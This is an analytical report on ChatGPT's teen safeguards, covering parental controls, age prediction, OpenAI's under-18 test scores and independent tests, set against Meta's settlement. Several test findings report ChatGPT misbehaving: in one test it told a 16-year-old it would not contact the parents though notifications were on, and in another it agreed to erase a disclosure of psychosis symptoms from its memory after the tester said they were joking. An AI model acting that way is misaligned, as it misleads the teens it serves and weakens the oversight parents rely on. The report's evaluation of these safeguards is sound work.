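OpenAI's blueprints and the Meta settlement suggest six lessons. The table lists an OpenAI measure for each, with years counted from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

| Lesson | OpenAI's measure | Date | Years after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect teens before wide adoption | Parental controls and extra content protections | 29 September 2025 | 2.8 |
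| Make protection the default | Age prediction | 20 January 2026 | 3.1 |
| Limit time | Quiet Hours | 29 September 2025 | 2.8 |
| | More frequent break reminders | 16 July 2026 | 3.6 |
| Involve parents | Linked accounts and notifications | 29 September 2025 | 2.8 |
| Consult experts | Outside advice on parental controls | By 29 September 2025 | Up to 2.8 |
| Publish evidence | Under-18 test results for its models | 18 August 2026 | 3.7 |

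OpenAI missed the first lesson with ChatGPT. It launched parental controls while Pew was conducting a survey in which 59% of American teens said they had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT's general rules on harmful content already covered users of every age, but most of what OpenAI now describes as essential for teenagers came after a majority of them had tried the product.

In Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls*, Stephen Balkam, the founder of the Family Online Safety Institute, criticized ChatGPT's 2025 parental controls at the time as "a kind of retrofitting" in response to public pressure. Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment* compared them with YouTube Kids, which YouTube created only after children were already regularly using its main site.

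OpenAI was still quicker than Meta to add protections for teenagers. Instagram opened in 2010, and Meta introduced Teen Accounts, with automatic protections, in 2024. But comparing the number of years is too favorable to OpenAI, because ChatGPT spread much faster than Instagram did. A company whose product can reach most teenagers within three years has less time to add protections after launch.

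In the July post, OpenAI wrote that protecting young people online "requires continuous progress". That is a reasonable answer for risks that are new or hard to foresee, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took almost three years to let parents link their accounts, an ordinary feature that Instagram already had in 2022.

OpenAI joined Balkam's institute in 2026. By then, the institute had tested the parental controls with a simulated teen account and found weaknesses, including problems with age assurance and delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. OpenAI deserves credit for joining an organisation that had criticised it, but its membership doesn't show that Balkam has changed his mind about the retrofitting.

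Sora is a better example of OpenAI acting early, because OpenAI launched the app with parental controls. But Common Sense Media gave Sora a poor rating, so those controls were not enough to make it safe.

### Making protection the default

In September 2025 OpenAI called parental controls "the most effective way" for parents to make sure their teens got the age-appropriate version of ChatGPT. Emily Cherkin, a parent of two teens in Seattle, told Consumer Reports that controls like these put "the burden on parents" to find and change settings, and that the company should build a safer product instead.

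OpenAI has since moved towards Cherkin's position. Age prediction can apply the teen settings without a parent doing anything, and ChatGPT for Teens turns on its content protections by default. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the aim was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls", according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*. If the default protections work, this is OpenAI's best answer to the complaint about burdening parents.

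The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI can by default use teenagers' chats to train its models, unless the teen or a parent opts out. One claim in the case against Meta was that it had used children's data to train generative AI without parental consent. That claim concerned children under 13, to whom stricter federal rules apply, so OpenAI's practice isn't the same. But OpenAI could still learn from the Meta case by making training opt-in for teens.

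OpenAI does better on advertising. It shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to teens, while the settlement lets Meta keep targeting teens with ads.

### Limiting time

ChatGPT has no daily limit for teens, and it stays available overnight unless a parent or the teen sets Quiet Hours. Meta's settlement is stricter than OpenAI's policy on this point, because the two-hour limit on Instagram applies even if a parent does nothing.

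In its European blueprint, OpenAI argued against "prescriptive one-size fits all defaults" and for rules aimed at particular risks, such as emotional dependency. The argument has some merit, since a fixed time limit would treat two hours of exam revision the same as two hours of short videos.

But OpenAI's own figures on how long teens spend in ChatGPT suggest that a two-hour cap would inconvenience very few of them. It would mostly affect the heavy users whom parents and researchers worry about. OpenAI could also exempt Study Mode, so that a student could keep studying chemistry after reaching the cap.

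Meta's limits have exemptions too. They don't count direct messages, because Meta wants teens to "stay connected with friends and family", and China Daily reported that long videos don't count either. Meta's reason for exempting messages doesn't apply to conversations with ChatGPT, which look like messaging but don't involve a friend or relative.

A default night block would be easier to justify than a daily cap. Few teens need homework help between midnight and 6 a.m., and those who do could ask a parent to lift the block. The main argument against a night block is that a distressed teen might turn to ChatGPT and find it locked. OpenAI could address that by showing a crisis line on the locked screen.

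### Do parents use parental controls?

Experience with social media suggests that most parents won't use parental controls. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Only a single-digit percentage of the parents using supervision had changed any of their child's settings, so parents had adjusted the settings of fewer than 1% of teens on Instagram.

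The numbers came from unnamed people familiar with Meta's business, and Instagram had introduced the tool only that year, so uptake may have risen since. Controls on devices are more popular. In a Family Online Safety Institute survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17, about half of parents used them on tablets and fewer on other devices, according to Fortune (2025). TikTok partly funded the study, though the institute said the company had no influence on the results. Balkam also told Fortune that in an earlier survey many parents admitted asking their children to help set up the controls.

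Common Sense Media concludes from social media that parental controls "don't help most families because people don't understand or ..." ChatGPT's controls are also difficult to adopt because the teen must agree to link accounts. Pew's survey suggested that many parents don't know their teen uses chatbots, and those parents have no reason to propose linking accounts.

If uptake of ChatGPT's parental controls were as low as Instagram's in 2022, fewer than 10% of teens would have a linked parent. The other teens' parents could not be notified, even if OpenAI's systems detected a crisis. Uptake could also be lowest among the teens who most need it, because teens who are hiding something from their parents are unlikely to accept an invitation to link accounts.

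Common Sense Media asked in August how many families had linked their accounts, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure, though it would be one of the easiest for the company to release. OpenAI agrees that uptake matters. It wrote in the European blueprint that parental tools should be "easy to find and actively promoted". Parental controls can be worth having for the families that use them, but with uptake this uncertain they are a poor basis for protecting teenagers in general.

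### Consulting experts

OpenAI took advice on its first parental controls, and in July it said it had also consulted the American Psychological Association, a network of physicians and its own Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

Hopelab, an organisation that works on young people's mental health, argues that social media companies usually added screen-time tools and age checks afterwards, with little input from specialists in adolescent development or from young people. It sees this lack of advice as one of the failures of the social media era. OpenAI's consultations are an improvement on that practice.

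However, Meta also says that it has "consistently partnered with parents and experts", and the states sued it anyway. The test is whether a company follows advice that goes against its interests. Common Sense Media helped with OpenAI's controls in 2025. A year later, its institute recommended turning off teens' access to ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the safeguards worked, but OpenAI has kept access open.

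The experts also have little research on AI to draw on. Hopelab commissioned a review of every peer-reviewed study of adolescent AI use from 2020 to 2025. The reviewers found 82, of which fewer than 15% dealt with mental health and none examined effects on the developing brain. Research is lagging behind the product, as it did with social media. That evidence takes years to gather, but OpenAI chose to offer ChatGPT to 13-year-olds before it existed.

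### Publishing evidence

According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research and messages, obtained through the lawsuit, that showed the company understood the risks its designs posed to minors. If parents and researchers had seen that material years earlier, they could have acted on it without waiting for a trial.

In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing test results for under-18s in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. OpenAI said the tests cover difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content and age-restricted goods. They measure how well a model's replies meet OpenAI's own standards for teens, but not whether parents receive notifications in time or how months of use affect a 14-year-old.

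The Youth AI Safety Institute credited OpenAI with publishing more about ChatGPT for Teens than many companies do about a launch, but found that the company had released no safety data for individual features, so a school or parent couldn't check its claims about them. Meta must now accept annual reviews by an independent auditor for five years and share data from consenting users with a new research foundation.

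Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thinks OpenAI is repeating the industry's habits. In Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), he wrote that the company's response "comes from the same old playbook" and compared Altman with Mark Zuckerberg for offering half-measures to calm public anger. He also warned that other technology companies had promised to protect children and failed to follow through. The statement dates from April and concerns a different document from the July post, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI has delivered several features since then, but it can still withdraw most of them at any time, while Meta has to keep most of its new protections for ten years.

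## How do the safeguards work, and which teenagers do they reach?

ChatGPT applies most of its teen safeguards automatically to any account it treats as a teen's. Parents can set limits or receive notifications only if the teen has also agreed to link accounts. A teen who signed up as an adult gets neither the automatic safeguards nor the parental controls unless age prediction identifies the account as a teen's. Age prediction works by checking accounts, so it doesn't cover teens who use ChatGPT without logging in.

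### From sign-up to the teen settings

If a 14-year-old opens a ChatGPT account and gives her real date of birth, OpenAI automatically places her in ChatGPT for Teens.

Adult accounts have fewer restrictions, and Semafor pointed out that teenagers have little incentive to give their real age or connect a parent's account. OpenAI's answer is age prediction, which doesn't rely on teenagers being honest.

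In January, OpenAI said its age prediction model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use over time. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics a user talks about. If a user claims to be 20 but is inactive during school hours and asks about ninth-grade biology at 4 pm, the account would presumably still look young. A mother's account might also look young if she uses it to help her son with his homework.

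OpenAI said in January that it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. It didn't say how confident it has to be. That threshold matters most for new accounts, which have almost no history to go on.

The system can also change its prediction later. After an update in October, it keeps checking new signals and moves users into the teen settings when they seem to belong there, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Maya could therefore use the adult version for weeks before ChatGPT moved her. She would then get an email and a prompt to verify her age, and her account would stay active.

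Adults whom ChatGPT has mistakenly placed under the teen protections can have them removed by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Adults who would rather not send a selfie can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on.

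Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account. This is convenient for adults, but it could make a mistaken verification hard to correct. If Maya persuaded her 21-year-old sister to take the verification selfie, OpenAI would presumably never run age prediction on Maya's account again.

### How often is age prediction wrong?

OpenAI gave no error rate when it announced the rollout in January. The best available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, which other outlets summarised. According to Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder added that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week.

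Based on these figures, about 12 million minors would be in the adult version. The true number could be much lower, because ChatGPT doesn't need to guess the age of a teen who has already given it. OpenAI has also changed the system since March.

The error rate worried people inside OpenAI because the company was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. Keegan wrote that OpenAI's council of mental health experts unanimously opposed the plan. The company delayed the feature, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

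Age prediction also misclassifies some adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen settings who felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. It is unclear how common these errors are.

The age prediction model estimates the probability that an account belongs to a minor, and OpenAI has to choose how high that probability must be before the teen settings apply. With a lower threshold, fewer teens are missed, but more adults get the teen settings.

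The table shows this with an invented example of a million accounts registered to adults, 50,000 of which really belong to teens. Only the 12% in the middle row comes from a real report.

| Bar for the teen settings | Teens missed | Adults misplaced | Adults' share of accounts in the teen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,500 (5%) | 95,000 (10%) | 67% |
| Medium | 6,000 (12%) | 28,500 (3%) | 39% |
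| High | 15,000 (30%) | 9,500 (1%) | 21% |

Adults far outnumber teens posing as adults, so misclassifying even a small share of adults puts many of them in the teen settings. With the low threshold, two out of three accounts in those settings would belong to adults.

It still seems right to apply the teen settings on fairly weak evidence that a user is under 18. An adult placed there by mistake loses some features and can get them back with a selfie, while a teen the system misses gets an AI that treats them as an adult on sex, dieting and violence. But OpenAI has a financial reason to require stronger evidence, since it shows no ads to accounts in the teen settings. If it published how often it misclassifies adults and how often it misclassifies teens, outsiders could see which error it tolerates more. In August, Common Sense Media asked how well OpenAI detects teens who have given a false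 age or aren't logged in.

### What ChatGPT should and shouldn't tell a teen

According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, the Under-18 Principles call for ChatGPT to take extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit content, dangerous activities and substances, body image, disordered eating, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

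The August 2026 update added the rules against romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence, and implying that ChatGPT has feelings or consciousness.

Suppose Maya writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands her. A reply that follows these rules could be kind about her bad day and ask whether she has a friend or an aunt she could talk to. It shouldn't tell her that it loves her or that she doesn't need anyone else. Even "I'm so happy you came back" would arguably break the rule about feelings. This rule is harder to follow than a ban on explicit content because ordinary politeness often sounds like emotion.

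OpenAI applies the rules in two layers, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for the models it released on 6 August. One layer is in the model itself, which OpenAI trains with extra safety data to behave differently when the user seems to be under 18, with stricter limits than for adults on topics such as sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods. OpenAI also trains the model to recognise when a teen needs support and to encourage contact with parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people.

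The other layer sits outside the model and limits what reaches the teen even if the model makes a mistake. One setting, "Reduce sensitive content", covers graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. The setting is on by default, and teens with linked accounts can't change it. A linked parent may be able to turn it off, but the other teen protections stay on. When OpenAI introduced these filters for linked accounts in 2025, it acknowledged that guardrails are "not foolproof" and that people can deliberately get around them.

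### Test scores for under-18s

The under-18 results in the August system card come from tests on some of the hardest cases OpenAI could draw from real use, including attempts to trick the model. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table compares the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous ChatGPT model, with the two August models: GPT-5.6 Sol, for subscribers to the more expensive plans, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna.

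| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, as in the card's similar tests for all ages, about one in five of Sol's replies to the eating disorder cases fell short. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary conversations about food. But some teens have difficult conversations about food, and until August the replies in those cases fell short more than a third of the time.

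The improvement may also be less certain than it looks. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the August models and the earlier ones. A rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would normally be significant in a test with a few hundred cases, so the test may have been quite small.

The same system card reports a more worrying result from a test of long conversations, which wasn't specific to teens. OpenAI had a simulated user keep talking to the model about self-harm and measured the share of the model's messages that followed its safety policies. Sol scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop from the previous model's 0.967. OpenAI said it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. But Adam Raine's parents blame conversations that went on for months, so a test of long conversations is closer to their case than a test of single replies.

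GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, did better than Sol in all six under-18 categories. The largest gains were in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities, where Sol had been weakest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI had built the teen rules into post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text.

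OpenAI tested Astra with the under-18 protections switched on, so the scores describe what a teen gets if ChatGPT knows or guesses that they are a teen. If Maya passes as a 20-year-old, her parents can learn very little from the scores.

### What a parent can set

Each teen can link to only one parent, though a parent can link to several teens, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If a teen's parents are separated, only one of them can manage the teen's settings and receive notifications.

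Most features are on when the accounts are linked, including voice, image generation and, in most places, memory. The parent can switch them off. The parent can also stop ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks for the user, from using its built-in browser or connecting its code to online services. Study Mode by default, Study Hours and Quiet Hours are all off at first, so a parent who only links the accounts will get notifications but will not limit the teen's time.

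Quiet Hours can cover several periods in a day. Maya's mother could set one from 9 pm to 7 am and another during dinner. But the restriction applies to the account, so Maya might get around it by logging out, and she could certainly open another company's chatbot.

Break reminders don't require a linked account. When OpenAI made them more frequent in July, it didn't say how many minutes of use would trigger one. A reminder only encourages the teen to stop, so a parent who wants a firm limit has to use Quiet Hours.

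If Maya unlinks her account, her mother can no longer change settings or receive safety notifications. OpenAI also ends the link when it identifies Maya as having turned 18, and tells them both.

### From a flag to a parental notification

If Maya has a linked account and writes that she wants to hurt herself, the process for telling her mother has three steps:

1. OpenAI's systems flag the conversation as a possible risk.
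2. A small team of specially trained people reviews it.
3. If the reviewers see a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or push notification.

When OpenAI introduced parental alerts in 2025, it accepted that some would be false because it thought alerting a parent was better than staying silent. That is sensible for self-harm, where a missed warning can be fatal and a false one usually leads to an awkward conversation. OpenAI was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

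Since August, parents have also been able to receive notifications about behaviour that may be a sign of disordered eating. The notifications cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT Work or the coding tool Codex.

The message briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest where to find support. It never includes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't give parents a transcript. Maya's mother might learn that there is a serious concern about self-harm, but not what Maya wrote or how ChatGPT answered.

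OpenAI warns that the notifications are "not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns. They may not start until a few hours after the accounts are linked. Outside testers found that the system failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

### When OpenAI closes a teen's account over violence

OpenAI sends the notice it added in July only when it permanently closes a linked teen's account, and talk about news, fiction or games isn't meant to trigger it. OpenAI may use a different review process for violence than for self-harm, and the help page doesn't say whether a person always checks the case first.

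OpenAI didn't name an event that prompted the notice. In April, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) had mentioned mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials as background to OpenAI's work on violence. The Tumbler Ridge shooting most likely prompted the notice, because OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months before the shooting without telling the police.

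The July notice lets OpenAI tell a parent when a teen's conversations are alarming but don't meet its threshold for a police referral. A parent may know things that OpenAI can't, such as whether there is a gun in the house or whether the teen has been fighting with someone at school.

The main weakness is that the parent learns so little. In her endorsement, Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, said a notification should come "with a route to more context". OpenAI's messages may include links to resources or details for contacting support, but not the words that led to the closure. A father could learn that his son's account was closed because of violence without knowing whether his son had made a sick joke about a teacher or written a list of classmates' names, and he would need to react very differently to each.

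OpenAI withholds the words to protect the teen's privacy. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), the company said it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. Vaishnavi J thinks the idea of a conflict between safety and privacy is "not entirely wrong", but warns that people have used child safety as a pretext for weakening privacy protections.

Privacy has a practical purpose too. Teens who expect their parents to read what they write may unlink the account, lie to ChatGPT or move to another chatbot, and then no one will get a warning. Some teens also have a parent who would react to a notification with anger or violence.

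It therefore seems reasonable to keep conversations about self-harm private, since the notification already prompts the parent to check on the teen. The case for sharing more is stronger when other people are in danger. OpenAI could share only the few sentences that led it to close the account. The teen would lose some privacy, but the father in the example would have a much better idea of what to do next.

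### The October limits on weapons information

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would restrict teens' access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) noted that AI companies were facing more scrutiny over their role in detecting threats.

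OpenAI's stricter limits for teenagers were not yet in place when the headlines announced them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quoted the company as "working to apply" the limits to users it predicts are under 18. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to start rolling out within weeks.

When an adult's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT becomes more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Teens will get the more cautious version even without warning signs. A 16-year-old who asks how a burglar alarm works for a physics project may therefore get a vaguer answer than her older brother would. The loss seems small, since she can ask a teacher or look in a library, but it limits OpenAI's promise that teens can explore freely.

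Other changes apply to everyone. Constantin reported that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and won't reconstruct them, though people can still ask how the attacks affected victims and how to recognise warning signs. It will also be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

By late November, OpenAI had begun to introduce notifications to linked parents about ended conversations and temporary suspensions. These should reach parents earlier than a notice that the account has been permanently closed. However, only ordinary text chats can trigger them, so a teen who talks about violence in voice mode won't trigger one.

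OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. It didn't say how many of these involved teens. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

### Who gets what

The table shows how the safeguards apply to four teens. The third has claimed to be an adult and has no linked parent.

| Safeguard | Linked teen | Unlinked teen | Teen registered as an adult | Logged-out teen |
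|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for users of all ages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under-18 Principles and teen filters | Yes, but a parent may turn off one filter | Yes | Only if age prediction spots them | Probably not |
| October weapons limits for teens | Yes, once in force | Yes, once in force | Only if age prediction spots them | Probably not |
| More frequent break reminders | Yes | Yes | Only if age prediction spots them | Probably not |
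| No ads | Yes | Yes | Only if age prediction spots them | No |
| Quiet Hours set by a parent | If the parent turns them on | No | No | No |
| Parental notifications | Yes | No | No | No |

The last column has "probably not" because OpenAI describes age prediction as applying to accounts. If a teenager uses ChatGPT without an account, it has no stated age or account history to use.

OpenAI hasn't said how many teens are in each group. Out of 1,000 teens with accounts, roughly 880 would have the teen filters and fewer than 100 would have a parent OpenAI could notify, if age prediction puts 88% of them in the teen settings and parents link accounts about as rarely as they did on Instagram in 2022. Both rates come from second-hand reports and could be quite inaccurate.

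OpenAI can increase the first number by improving age prediction. Increasing the second is harder, because a teen has to accept the link and can end it at any time. OpenAI could require a linked parent for younger users, perhaps those under 16, but that would give some of them another reason to claim to be adults.

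## What did independent tests of the safeguards find?

The October assessment, the fullest independent test of ChatGPT's teen safeguards, found that ChatGPT generally refused to help teens harm themselves but often failed to direct teens in danger to professional help. It also did teens' homework on request, talked to them like a friend, and rarely triggered a parental notification.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that OpenAI's announcement would lead parents to expect that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble, won't act like their child's friend, and won't simply do the homework. Torney said ChatGPT for Teens behaved much like the previous version on all three counts.

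### How the institute tested ChatGPT

Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May to test AI products that children use. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, the institute's researchers had just spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teen accounts. They reran the same prompts after the launch, which let them compare the two versions.

The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Together they included more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round. The first round began three days before OpenAI published the July post, so it shows how well ChatGPT protected teens when the company made its case for giving them access.

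The mental health part of the test used 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis referral, so they couldn't adjust the standard after seeing ChatGPT's replies. Testers counted a reply as a referral if it named a crisis hotline, a specific health professional or a general medical resource. They recorded separately whether ChatGPT told the teen to talk to a trusted adult.

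### Crisis referrals

The table shows the Youth AI Safety Institute's results for those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent. The numbers in brackets are approximate, calculated from the percentages.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% (66) | 23% (46) |
| A specific health professional | 68% (137) | 58% (117) |
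| A general medical resource | 46% (92) | 37% (74) |
| Any crisis referral | 77% (155) | 74% (149) |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% (175) | 94% (189) |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% (177) | 78% (157) |

ChatGPT gave no crisis referral for about 46 of the 201 prompts before the launch and about 52 after it. The six additional misses could easily be due to chance, since ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary. But missing about a quarter of these cases is a serious failure in either version. The institute expects a product to catch at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, which would allow about 10 misses in 201. It applies that standard separately to each type of severe harm, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania.

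A reply without a referral could still be helpful. After the launch, all but about 12 of the 201 replies suggested turning to a trusted adult, including at least 40 of the 52 without a referral. For many teens, telling a parent is the best first step. A hotline matters most when a teen is afraid of a parent or alone at two in the morning, because telling a parent is much less useful then.

The fall in the number of replies that named a hotline, from about 66 to 46, is harder to put down to chance. It was also very uneven:

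| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Percentages for topics with fewer prompts could vary a lot. Still, the drop from 63% to 3% for depression looks like the result of a change in how OpenAI set up ChatGPT. The company may have wanted to reserve hotlines for clearer emergencies, but that wouldn't explain the drop for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them needed any.

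OpenAI disputes the finding, saying its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true, because ChatGPT would show more hotlines if more teens used it once school started, or if hotlines came up more often in chats about drugs, even if depressed teens saw fewer. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish the share of teens in a crisis who got a referral.

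The institute's clinicians thought much of the advice after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than in July. On a 13-year-old's account, for example, ChatGPT refused to help hide signs of an eating disorder from the teen's mother, recognised symptoms of physical danger and repeatedly told the teen to see a paediatrician.

The replies were about half as long as before but harder to read. On identical prompts, the average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth. One reply used "phantosmia", which means smelling something that isn't there. Few 13-year-olds would know the word, especially when frightened.

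The share of ChatGPT's replies to the serious prompts that included a question also fell, from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. ChatGPT had often asked these questions to check whether the teen was safe at that moment. OpenAI may have been responding to complaints that ChatGPT drags conversations out. If so, it should have cut the offers to keep talking, which still ended many replies, rather than the questions.

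Some failures were careless. ChatGPT asked a tester to choose between two versions of a reply during a conversation about psychosis, and asked for an app store rating during one about disordered eating. When another tester described symptoms of psychosis and then said they were joking, ChatGPT agreed to erase the disclosure from its memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult.

These results don't necessarily contradict the high self-harm scores in OpenAI's own under-18 tests, because a reply might meet the company's standards without naming a hotline.

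### Parental notifications

To test what triggers a parental notification, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account. Testers posed as four invented teens, aged 13 to 17, who were in danger from suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The testers were explicit about the danger from the first few messages, and the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received a notification.

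OpenAI replied that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications work. It added this to its help page only after reviewing the assessment. The company called the findings inaccurate and said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

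The institute checked its records and found that it had linked some of the accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. Its director, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts produced no notifications even after the activation period.

OpenAI's objection is partly right. Testing an account in the first three hours after it is linked reveals very little about how the system works for a family that linked its accounts months ago. Only the accounts linked for longer are good evidence, and the institute hasn't said how many there were. If there were five, a system that catches 40% of such conversations would miss all five about 8% of the time, while one that catches 90% would do so about once in 100,000 tries. Even five misses would therefore be strong evidence that the system is unreliable, though not that it never works.

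The delay is also a problem for parents. A mother who links accounts one evening because she is worried about her son would reasonably assume that notifications work straight away.

Two other accounts, which the institute used for its longer mental health tests, did trigger notifications. On the first, before the launch, testers sent 541 prompts that called for a crisis referral. OpenAI sent two notifications, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On the second, after the launch, testers sent 251 such prompts, and OpenAI again sent two notifications, each within an hour of the testers raising the topic. A separate notification for each prompt would be excessive, but OpenAI didn't repeat either of these two as the conversations continued, and neither included the time of the chat.

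The institute concluded from this that notifications depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious any single conversation is. If that is right, a teen who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then has a first crisis would get little protection.

The dates cast some doubt on that explanation. The post-launch notification about suicide or self-harm came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round began. Unless the testers had used the account earlier, it had only a few days of history. The notification about disordered eating came from a test on 11 September, the day after OpenAI introduced such notifications. Eating-disorder conversations on the new accounts before 10 September could not have triggered one.

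Another possible explanation is that these two accounts had active links and most of the new accounts did not. The only evidence against this is the new accounts that had been linked for more than three hours, so the institute should publish how many there were, when it tested them and what the conversations were about.

In one test, ChatGPT told a tester using a 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact the parents, although notifications were on. A teen could rely on that assurance when deciding what to write, then find that OpenAI had emailed a parent.

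The institute compared ChatGPT's notifications with the response from mental health apps built for teens, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those apps have a narrower purpose and can be designed entirely around responding to crises, so ChatGPT can't easily meet the same standard. Not all such apps are safe, though. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) gave one of the most popular AI therapy apps the same "unacceptable" rating as ChatGPT.

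### Homework

The institute asked ChatGPT for finished homework 40 times on each of two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old. The assignments were an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing task. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT showed a homework reminder in 91% of the tests but completed the assignment in every test, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

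OpenAI had said the reminders could "redirect" teens to Study Mode, but in these tests they only suggested it.

Study Mode did better when the testers chose to work through the problem. ChatGPT then generally taught them instead of completing it. But it often offered to show them the answer, in 43% of replies on the 13-year-old's account during Study Hours set by a parent, and in 90% on the 17-year-old's. The testers could also leave Study Mode during Study Hours, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

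OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it had designed Study Hours this way after consulting education experts and teens, and had not intended a hard lock. That is a defensible choice for a 17-year-old who has already tried the problem and wants to check the answer. However, a parent who sets Study Hours probably expects a firmer limit. The experiment in Turkey is also a reason for concern, because students learned less when they could ask for the answer.

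Other people who tried ChatGPT's study features reached similar conclusions, though on much less evidence. In The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), columnist Brian X. Chen found that the new mode still did a user's homework. In BAIC Center's *BAIC Weekly* (2026), a newsletter with AI advice for families and classrooms, two reviewers tried 21 prompts at the level of grades 4, 7 and 11 and thought Study Mode didn't fix ChatGPT's tendency to please users. OpenAI's terms don't allow fourth-graders to use ChatGPT, so the company's promises don't cover that part of the test.

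### Friend-like language and roleplay

ChatGPT refused every request for sexual or romantic roleplay in the institute's tests, before and after the launch. Its advice on friendships, family conflict, coming out and puberty was generally suitable for the teen's age.

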